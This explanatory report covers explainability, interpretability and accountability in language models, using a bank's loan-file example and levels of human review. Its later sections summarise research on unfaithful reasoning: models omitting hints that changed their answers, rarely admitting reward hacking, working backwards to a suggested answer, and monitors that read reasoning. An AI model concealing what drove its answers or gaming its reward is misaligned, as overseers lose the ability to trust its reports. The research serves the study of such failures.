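# Explainability, interpretability and accountability in large language models, and how much human review to require

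## The three terms and the levels of human review

People want explainability, interpretability and accountability from artificial intelligence systems, and lately above all from large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In everyday use, people often confuse the three terms. A woman whose bank has turned down her loan because of a computer's report may ask the bank to "explain" it. She may want to know how the computer arrived at the report, what the report means for her chances next time, or who at the bank is answerable for it. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Because a model produces text far faster than anyone can read it, people also have to decide how much of its output to check, and in what portions.

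Suppose a baker applies to a bank for a loan to buy a second oven. Her file contains 140 pages of tax returns, account statements and letters. A language model summarizes the file in one page, and a loan officer reads that page and decides whether to approve the loan.

### What a language model computes

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The function then transforms those lists in successive layers, largely by multiplying and adding. The multipliers are the model's weights. A training procedure set these billions of weights by repeatedly adjusting them to better predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, so no programmer chose any of them individually.

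Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose central operation is attention. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, which the model computes by multiplying the token lists by three different sets of weights, and d is the length of a query. When the query of the token "income" closely matches the key of a figure on page 90 of the baker's file, much of that figure's value goes into the updated list for "income".

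After the last layer the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a simple rule turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The operator sets the temperature, T. Suppose the summary so far reads "The applicant's income is", and only three continuations are possible: "stable" with a score of 2, "seasonal" with 1 and "irregular" with 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent; at T = 0.5, they are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (engineers call this sampling), appends it to the text and runs the whole function again for the next token.

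At T = 1, the model describes the baker's income as "irregular" in about one run in eleven, given the same file and with the software working correctly. A full account of how it produced that word would include billions of multiplications and a random draw. Older lending software was easier to explain. If it flagged an account for two months of missing deposits, one could point to the rule a programmer had written.

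A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands. The program might let the model look up a credit record, write to the baker for a missing tax return or enter a refusal in the bank's system. The program carries out each command, adds the result to the text that the model works from, and repeats this until the task is complete. A wrong sentence in a summary does harm only if someone acts on it, but the program will carry out a wrong command unless a reviewer stops it first.

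### NIST's definitions and the psychology behind them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to distinguish these terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The chapter defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of the systems' output "in the context of their designed functional purposes". It adds that transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what that means to the user. In the baker's file, the "how" is the chain of multiplications and random draws, and the meaning is what the officer can learn from "seasonal income" about paying for an oven in sixty monthly instalments.

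The chapter does not define accountability. NIST writes only that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability presupposes transparency. It uses "transparency" to mean how much information people who deal with a system can get about it and its outputs.

These definitions may change, because NIST is revising the framework, according to its page *AI Risk Management Framework*. So far there is little sign that the revision will affect them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice at the head of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The notice does not mention explainability, and NIST still publishes the 2023 wording. Since the autumn of 2026, some US agencies have replaced "artificial intelligence"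 with "super intelligence", following an executive order. NIST renamed its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) accordingly, but the page still lists the framework under its old title.

The NIST report *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a body of experimental work on memory and judgement. The theory holds that people store the same information in several forms at once. One is a detailed, verbatim record. Others are gists, which are simple, imprecise representations that keep only the differences that matter. When people decide, they prefer the least precise gist that still separates the options. Broniatowski places explanation near the verbatim end, as a detailed description of how an output came about, and treats interpretation as the gist.

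Broniatowski's simplest example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's computer has detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. A medical example shows the difference more clearly. A simple statistical model puts the chance that a patient's sore throat is bacterial at 5 to 10 percent and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation lists the model's coefficients and the patient's values (fever, cough, swollen lymph nodes and so on) and shows the arithmetic that combines them. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help and might have unpleasant side effects, and that needless use can harm others by increasing antibiotic resistance. A doctor can weigh that against what she knows of the patient, and he notes that an expert might still prescribe antibiotics to be safe.

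Broniatowski argues that more detail does not necessarily improve understanding, because the theory holds that people encode gist and verbatim detail in parallel rather than extracting the gist from the detail. He gives the example of two hypothetical programs that sort online accounts into malicious and harmless, with equal numbers of each. One is right 52.4 percent of the time and the other 26.7 percent. Given the same figures, a novice prefers the program with the higher number, while an expert sees that 52.4 percent is about as good as a coin toss and that reversing the other program's answers would make it right 73.3 percent of the time.

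Some direct evidence suggests that detail can fail to help people, or even hurt. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which people who saw a transparent model with only a few input features predicted no more accurately than others. They may also have become worse at correcting the model's mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. He also cites early data in which a leading explanation technique did not improve people's accuracy, while a more accurate AI system did. People who are good with numbers, or who enjoy mental effort, get more out of precise information than others do. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability or explainability can apply to everyone, though he thinks one could define a measure for a particular audience if one knew its mix of skills and temperaments.

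The report's worked examples may not fully carry over to language models, because they are logistic regressions, which are small enough that their coefficients fit on a card. Broniatowski himself notes that people cannot analyse deep neural networks so easily. In his antibiotics case a correct but unhelpful explanation exists, whereas in the baker's case nobody can write one down in full. The part about gist depends less on the type of model, since it concerns what the reader needs, and a loan officer's needs are the same whichever model is used.

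### What other people mean by "interpretability"

Many researchers use the words differently. Zachary Lipton complained in 2016, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and covered both models simple enough to follow and explanations added afterwards to models that are not. Cynthia Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, calls a model interpretable when its builders have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the domain, as in a credit model where a higher income can never lower the score. She uses "explainable" for an approach she likes much less, building a second model afterwards to explain a black box. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a similar usage as traditional in their field. In that usage, a person can understand an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, as it stands,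 and explainability applies to models too complex for that.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something a person can name, and for circuits, which are groups of connected components that together perform a task such as continuing a repeated pattern. One method, activation patching, replaces an internal value with the value from a different run and records whether the output changes. In NIST's terms, this work is explainability, despite the field's name. The work is also unfinished. Many of the studies that Atakishiyev and colleagues list examined GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards, and one of them, by Zhang and Nanda, found that different choices of metric and method in activation patching could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

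*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), uses "interpretability" for how models operate in general and "explainability" for why a model produced a specific output. NIST instead associates explainability with "how" and interpretability with "why".

The choice of definition can determine whether a supplier has met its contract. If the bank's contract with its software supplier calls for "an interpretable model", the supplier could probably not deliver a large language model at all under Rudin's definition. Under the Stanford definition, it could point to research on the model's internals, and under NIST's, it would have to show that loan officers understand what the summaries mean for their decisions. NIST announced on *AI Research* (2020), a page about its work on explainability, that it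 meant to develop a "metrologist's guide" (metrology is the science of measurement) to the field's confusing terminology. The page now carries a notice that NIST no longer updates it.

This report uses NIST's definitions and adds Broniatowski's requirement that the representation of the mechanism be accurate. Explainability is how far someone can accurately represent to a person the mechanisms that produced an output. Interpretability is how far a person can tell what an output means for the system's purpose. These definitions fit awkwardly with the name "mechanistic interpretability", but they provide a separate term for the loan officer's problem. The two Stanford terms separate general questions about a model from questions about a single output. Both concern what produced the text, and neither covers what the text means for a practical purpose, such as using an oven.

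### Faithful and plausible explanations

NIST suggests that an organisation can often address risks to interpretability by communicating "a description of why an AI system made a particular prediction". This is sound advice for a logistic regression, because anyone can check the description against the coefficients. It is weaker for a language model, because the model usually generates the description itself, and that text may be clear to a reader but false.

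An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Suppose the officer asks the model why it called the baker's income irregular, and it answers that there were no deposits in February and March. This is plausible because the statements do have that gap. But the model may have produced "irregular" because the word "freelance" appears on page one, and would have done so without the gap. Someone could check this by rerunning the file with "freelance" deleted and then with the missing deposits restored, many times each because of the random draws, but not by rereading the explanation.

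The issue is especially serious for stated reasoning, also known as chain of thought, which is the text that many models produce before their answer. It reads like a record of thinking. Atakishiyev and colleagues take the case of a model that starts with ten apples, subtracts three, adds five and arrives at twelve. The steps are correct, but they do not show whether the model did the arithmetic or matched the problem to similar ones in its training data. They attribute this difficulty to training, because a model that learns to predict the next token learns to produce plausible text and has no direct access to its own reasoning. Ziems and colleagues see a paradox for anyone who wants to earn users' trust, because stated reasoning may raise trust by looking plausible even when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Stated reasoning may sometimes be faithful, but a reader's satisfaction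 with it is not evidence either way.

### Accountability as a relation

Unlike the other two properties, accountability belongs to people and organisations rather than to outputs. The definition that fits best comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

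Each part is necessary. If the head of lending sends the baker a letter explaining the summary but no one can question her further, there is no forum. If an ombudsman can question her but his conclusions can have no consequences, the relation lacks its last element. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* adds that accountability takes place mainly after the fact, even though a forum may watch the actor as events unfold and the actor may anticipate having to justify herself later. A person who approves outputs beforehand is exercising control, but whether she is accountable depends on what happens if she approves a bad one.

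Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. A bank that advertises itself as "an accountable lender" is claiming the virtue. This section concerns only the mechanism, and one can check whether it exists by asking who the forum is.

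Accountability is related to responsibility and legal liability, and people often use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is a matter of duty, or of having brought something about. The loan officer is responsible for reading the file properly whether or not anyone ever asks her about it. Liability is a legal obligation to pay or to suffer a penalty. The bank may be liable to the baker and settle without anyone having justified anything. Conversely, the head of lending may have to defend herself before the bank's audit committee and lose her bonus although no one broke a law. The concepts overlap in practice because part of a forum's job is to work out who was responsible.

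A language model can generate an apology, but it cannot be the actor in this relation because no forum can dock its pay or revoke its licence. The actor has to be a person or an organisation, such as the officer, the bank or the supplier.

### Each property without the others

In the baker's loan example, any one of the three properties can be present without the other two. Suppose a research team has correctly traced how the model came to produce the word "seasonal". The loan officer still doesn't know whether "seasonal" counts for or against the oven, and the bank and its supplier have each signed a contract that makes the other responsible for mistakes, so in practice neither is. The output is explainable in that limited sense, but it isn't interpretable and no one is accountable for it.

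Suppose the page instead contains this sentence: "Winter takings would have covered the instalment in four of the past five years; the bank's lending rule requires five." The sentence is interpretable because the officer knows at once what it means for her decision, even though nobody can trace how the model arrived at it and nobody at the bank has to justify having relied on it. Its clear meaning doesn't guarantee that it is true.

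Accountability can also exist without explainability or interpretability. Suppose the page shows only a risk grade, "C3", which nobody can trace and nobody at the branch can connect with a decision about an oven. The head of lending must still defend the use of these grades before an ombudsman who can order the bank to compensate the baker. She has to justify the bank's conduct: why it bought the system, how it tested it and who checked the results. For that she needs a record of which file went in, which version of the model ran, what came out and who approved it, but not a full account of how the model works. NIST is therefore right that accountability presupposes transparency.

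Her position would be stronger if she had an explanation, because without one she cannot show directly that the grade did not depend on the baker's surname. She can show that the bank ran the same files under different surnames and the grades held steady, or that it never bases a refusal on a grade alone. Such measures are compensating controls, safeguards used in place of an explanation that nobody can supply. They may be adequate, but a forum can ask whether they were.

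### Levels of oversight and units of review

The three levels of human review differ in how closely people check a model's work. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, which some guides call "over the loop", the system runs on its own while a person watches and steps in when needed. With a human in command, people set the system's purpose, limits and degree of autonomy but do not review individual outputs.

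Official guidance for banks in the United States now uses two of these terms. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence* (2026), the new federal name for artificial intelligence. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), gives the definitions. Human-in-the-loop generally means review and approval before anyone uses an output or the system executes an action. Human-on-the-loop means active monitoring "with authority and practical ability to intervene". An employee who watches a thousand decisions an hour on a dashboard, but would need a day to reverse one of them, does not meet this second definition.

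The framework is guidance for examiners and creates no enforceable requirements for banks, but its main principle is useful. The graver the consequences of failure, the stricter the controls and the more direct the oversight should be, regardless of technical sophistication. According to the OCC, a simple rules-based agent that is allowed to initiate transactions could present a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The baker's summary falls between these examples. It is nominally a drafting aid, but if the officer has stopped opening the files, it in effect determines the decision and has the consequences of a lending system. Classifying the software therefore requires knowing how people use it. Morrison Foerster list reversibility and the volume of operations among the other factors on which the level of human involvement may depend.

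"In the loop" leaves open what exactly the person looks at. The unit that a person checks is the granularity of review, and it can be as fine as a single step or as coarse as the whole system:

- a step, such as the model's reading of one figure from a tax return;
- an action, such as a letter to the baker that an agent is about to send;
- a finished case, here the whole summary set against the whole file;
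- a sample of cases, say fifty of the month's summaries;
- the system as a whole, through its error rates, its test results and the limits on what it may do.

The level and unit of review are largely independent. Two banks may both have a human in the loop, but at one the human approves every letter an agent sends, and at the other only the finished case. The nominal unit may also differ from what is actually reviewed. An officer who signs off a summary without opening the file has checked that it reads well and is consistent, but has not checked it against the baker's affairs, even though the bank's records will show a human approval.

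Her lapse is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or even against one's own evidence. This bias is one reason the arrangement that looks most demanding may not be the safest. Review also takes time, and an officer who reads all 140 pages to verify one page loses the time the summary should save. Ziems and colleagues argue against putting a human in the loop indiscriminately, because it can lead to unnecessary verification and slow the work down. They think the right arrangement depends on the task and on the skills of both the person and the model. It may be an audit of the model's work, a back-and-forth conversation, or letting the model do the task alone. This is a judgement about design that they do not test, and it leaves open how a bank would know which arrangement suits each of its tasks.

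Any case in which someone relied on a language model, or on a similar system, raises four questions:

1. What can anyone truthfully say about how the output arose?
2. What did the output mean to the person who read it, given the decision that person had to make?
3. Who had to answer for it, to whom, and with what possible consequences?
4. What did a human actually review, and at what point?

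## Two experiments on whether models describe their own workings correctly

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its answer. One is to trace the model's internal computation. The other is to change one thing in the input, then check whether the answer changes and whether the model mentions what changed it. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment of each kind in 2025, and in both they found models giving false accounts of how they had reached an answer. Researchers still disagree about how widely these findings apply, including whether stated reasoning becomes trustworthy when a task is too hard to do without it.

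### Building an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its method, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail, produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model arrived at a particular token.

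Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a large set of simple units called neurons, which process the information at each token. A single neuron tends to take part in many unrelated tasks, so one can rarely say what each active neuron stands for. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, with 30 million units of its own, which they call features. They trained it to reproduce the neurons' output as closely as possible while keeping few features active at once (on average 235 per token in the largest version for Haiku). Keeping few features active encourages each one to stand for one thing. A researcher labels a feature by reading passages that activate it, and many of the labels are ordinary ideas, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

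The "replacement model" is a rough copy of Haiku with features in place of its neurons. By the researchers' measure, its output differed from that of the neurons by about 22 percent. In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only half the time. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add the difference back in as "error nodes", which have no readable meaning, and copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, although Ameisen and colleagues point out that it may compute that output differently.

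Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the links between features easy to calculate. The strength of the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the weight connecting the two. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming links. If a feature for "the sum ends in 5" received 4 from one source, 1 from a second and −2 from a third, its total would be 3, and one could say which source had contributed most. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the parts of the graph that matter little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph accounts for. Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

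The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku, and the last step is to test it on Haiku itself. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin, and the graph suggests that it gets there partly through an internal representation of Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento. If it had still answered Austin, they would have had to give up the hypothesis about Texas.

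### How the model added 36 and 59

The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it correctly produced 95. The graph shows three parallel paths instead of the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and add up the tens.

One path deals only with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "lookup table" feature, which responds only to that combination and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model has in effect memorized the addition table for single digits. The other two paths estimate the size of the sum, one roughly and the other a little more precisely. They combine something near 36 with something near 60 and arrive at a sum of about 92. The paths then join to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

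Ameisen and colleagues tested this by interfering with one path at a time. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. That fits the graph rather well, because the intact estimate of size kept the answer in the nineties and the last digit was 8, as in 9 plus 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits and describe their results as largely consistent with the graph.

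Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its explanation described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced the longer prompt that contained the follow-up question, and found the same features active when the model produced 95. The first step of the explanation roughly corresponds to the lookup table, but the carrying does not appear in the graph, and the explanation leaves out the estimate of 92.

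The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights produced correct sums.

Nobody relied on this sum, so nobody had to answer for it, and 95 means the same to any reader. The only fault was in the explanation, which misdescribed how the model got its answer but was very good by ordinary standards. A reviewer who checked it line by line would have found no mistake, because it describes a valid way to get 95.

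In another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku's explanation of its answer roughly matched the reasoning traced in its graph. The researchers gave the model a short case history of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain under the ribs on the right, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked for the one further symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested disturbed vision, explaining that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but the graph contained features for it, which pregnancy and blood pressure had activated most strongly. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's first choice became loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem instead. This was a textbook case, though, and in a vaguer case about chest pain the researchers could not tell from the graph whether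 the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The most serious omission is attention. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model, a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The model chooses B, but the graph shows little more than that B was marked as correct somewhere inside the model, not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Error nodes can also hide the explanation. When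 a user asked for malicious code in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, make the more basic objection that people choose the labels and decide which features belong together, so they risk writing human concepts into the model and then treating them as discoveries. (Their paper puts the method's success rate at about 35 percent, but the lower figure is the researchers' own.) The intervention tests answer part of this objection. The researchers settled their labels and groups before they measured the effects, and if the group labelled "Texas" had been badly chosen, intervening on it would probably not have changed Austin to Sacramento. But a group can have the predicted effect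 and still do other things that its label leaves out, and Lindsey and colleagues themselves call the labels rough.

Pafla and colleagues also doubt that tracing of this kind helps the people who use a system. They imagine a clinic that uses a score to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal ECG adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a protein that heart damage releases) adds 1, age over 65 adds half a point, an obvious harmless cause subtracts 1, and the threshold is 2. An older patient with an abnormal ECG has 1.5 points and waits. When her blood test shows raised troponin, her score rises to 2.5 and she sees the specialist that day. Anyone at the desk can see what changed the decision. In their scenario, a chatbot doing the same job gives good reasons for its decision. But when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin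 result were different, it replies that it depends on the overall picture. They invented this exchange to illustrate an argument, so it is not evidence of how often chatbots behave this way. Still, even a perfect attribution graph would not give the doctor a dependable answer about what would change the result.

The method is hardly practical for a 140-page loan file, because it works poorly on long prompts and specialists must do a good deal of manual analysis for each output. A bank that wants to know whether its model's explanations are faithful needs a test that takes less work.

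### The hint experiment

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They answered multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Each question was given with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model answered A without a hint and C with a hint pointing to C, the hint had presumably changed its answer, and a faithful account of its reasoning should include the hint.

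Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeats the experiment on other models and defines the score like this:

faithfulness rate = influenced responses whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced responses

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, a hint moves 30 of its answers to the hinted option, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30. The acknowledgment rate is 12/30, or 40 percent. The other 70 answers are excluded because the hint did not move them to the hinted option. One weakness is that a model might have switched to the hinted option by chance. Young reduces this risk by setting the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most probable token.

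Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Both models' reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hints, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

They then tested whether further training would help. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and a program rewards it for correct final answers, regardless of its reasoning. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), this made the reasoning more faithful at first but soon stopped helping. A related test concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Even where training made the models rely on hints more, they acknowledged this less than 2 percent of the time, according to Young. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that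 better models will automatically explain themselves better, because rewarding correct answers gives a model no reason to mention how it reached them.

### Replications on newer models

Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. He gave each model 498 questions with six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint in words changed the model's answer to the one the hint named, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7 percent. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. For example, one model with 32 billion weights scored 56 percent and another of the same size scored 81 percent.

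These figures are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but they do not show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in the original experiment and 74.8 percent in Young's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

That judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young ran a second procedure, which accepted any response containing telltale words such as "professor" or "answer key" and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The two procedures disagreed widely on some types of hint.

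| Hint | What it tells the model | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by the keyword procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag attached to the question names this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
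| Unethical | Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth type moved the hinted option to first place in the list. It contained no words to acknowledge and rarely changed an answer.)

The first judge rated models least open about social pressure and most open about rule-breaking, while the second found that they almost always acknowledged the professor. The judges probably differed because a model can mention the professor's opinion, give an argument that looks independent of it, and still agree with him. Whether that explanation counts as faithful depends on whether it must only name an influence or also admit that the influence was decisive. Young reports that different automatic judges agreed on these hints barely more often than they would by chance. No person labelled a set of responses to settle the disagreement, so people reviewed only the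 design and the totals of this large experiment. It is reasonable to conclude that all twelve models leave out decisive influences fairly often, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

Young also searched the stated reasoning and the final answers separately for the telltale words. They appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. He takes this to mean that the models suppress in their answers what they have recognized in their reasoning. The gap may instead be due to the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask them to justify it. In either case, an officer who sees only the final answer would miss acknowledgements that the reasoning contained.

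The test may work less well on the most recent Claude models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's documentation as reporting that Claude Opus 4 uses such hints much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings hardly at all, which makes the tests less informative. Judging by its title, though, the post's conclusion is that these tests still mostly work. A model that ignores hints is safer in one respect, but the fact that it doesn't mention them is no evidence that it would disclose an influence that did change its answer.

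### Does stated reasoning explain anything?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw the broadest conclusion in this line of work, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They set three conditions for faithful reasoning. It must be sound by the standards of its subject, such as logic or law. It must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer. It must also be complete, disclosing everything that causally affected the answer, though it need not match every internal calculation.

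In an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the example questions in a prompt always had the correct answer in the same position. Two early models followed this pattern on a new question, then explained their choice without mentioning position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. In other cases, models made a mistake partway through their reasoning but still reached the right answer. For example, a model might calculate the long side of a right triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 in the next line without comment, so the 13 must have come from something other than the written steps.

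Barez and colleagues also looked at 1,000 recent research papers that use stated reasoning, and estimated that 244 present it as a way to make models interpretable. Among 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so. Barez and colleagues do not want people to stop using stated reasoning, since it often improves answers and helps people and models work together. They recommend against treating it as a sufficient explanation without a causal test like the one Anthropic's researchers applied to the sum.

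The standard may be too high even if the evidence is sound. The standard's first condition makes faithfulness depend on good reasoning, so a model that made a blunder and reported it accurately would count as unfaithful. Yet a bank investigating a wrong refusal needs exactly that kind of report. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the completeness condition. Any short verbal account of a vast parallel computation has to leave things out, so a missing hint may mean that the explanation is incomplete rather than false. The paper warns that optimizing for the hint score may produce models that mention hints but whose reasoning reflects the real grounds no better than before.

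That objection works better for some omissions than for others. When the hint is the reason the answer changed from A to C, an account that omits it leaves out what the reader needed to know. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which the reasoning went beyond omission. They gave Haiku a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that someone had already got 4 by hand. The next step was to multiply by 5, so the model needed a cosine of 0.8 to reach 4, and it wrote 0.8 (for an angle in radians the true value is about 0.76). The graph showed it working backwards from the 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. With a square root that the model could compute, it reached the correct result whatever they suggested.

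Defenders of stated reasoning argue that whether a model describes its reasoning honestly depends on whether it needs the written text to do the work. The contrast between the cosine and the square root might instead suggest that models are more honest about easy problems. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, treats stated reasoning as a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argues that a model can take in "the answer is C" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in the text. If the hint is itself a puzzle, the model has to work on it somewhere, and only the scratchpad has enough room.

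To test this, the researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, two colleagues email about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. The answer to the real question is 4 more than the pasta's original length, so a model has to add 3 and 8 to get 11, then add 4 to get 15. The researchers measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing out its reasoning, and classed a clue as needing written reasoning if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 percent or less under that condition. They attached the clues to mathematics problems that the models had failed ten times out of ten, and asked for a number instead of a multiple-choice letter, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

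Among 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning, the researchers found three in which a model plausibly hid what it was doing. They also built a detector from another language model, which read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3 percent of the runs in which the solver had used a clue, and it did nearly as well on clues so simple that the models often failed to mention them. A model's written reasoning may therefore show signs of an influence even when the model does not disclose it.

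Two features of the study limit its use to a bank. First, METR's main result rests on what it calls relaxed faithfulness, under which a response passes if it either acknowledges the clue or shows every major step from the clue to the answer. In one of its illustrations, a response passes even though the model claims the numbers came to it in a dream, because it then does the arithmetic correctly. Under a stricter test, which requires models to admit using the clue, they were unreliable even on hard clues. Second, the detector could raise more false alarms than correct ones if clue use were rare. It correctly cleared 96.2 percent of the runs in which no clue was present, but if one run in a hundred used a clue, then among 10,000 runs it would raise about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones, and someone would have to read all 475.

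The models had also ignored many of the clues until the researchers wrote an unusual prompt to make them pay attention. That prompt may also have made them more likely to mention the clues. But another study found the same central pattern. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families. They followed simple hints without disclosing them at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation hardly more often than the baseline. Dhoot was repeating work by Emmons and colleagues, who distinguish reasoning as rationalization, which justifies an answer after the fact, from reasoning as computation, which the model needs to find the answer.

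Research from September 2026 examines the same distinction more closely. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and observes whether the rest of the text follows the error or ignores it. It finds that models depend more on their written steps when tasks are harder. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* summarizes a study with a similar result, which also found that models trained specifically to reason depended more on their written steps, while larger models without such training tended to bypass them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It also observes that most studies judge a whole response or a whole model at once, so they cannot show which steps mattered. A reviewer who checks reasoning step by step may therefore spend much of her time on steps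 that had no effect.

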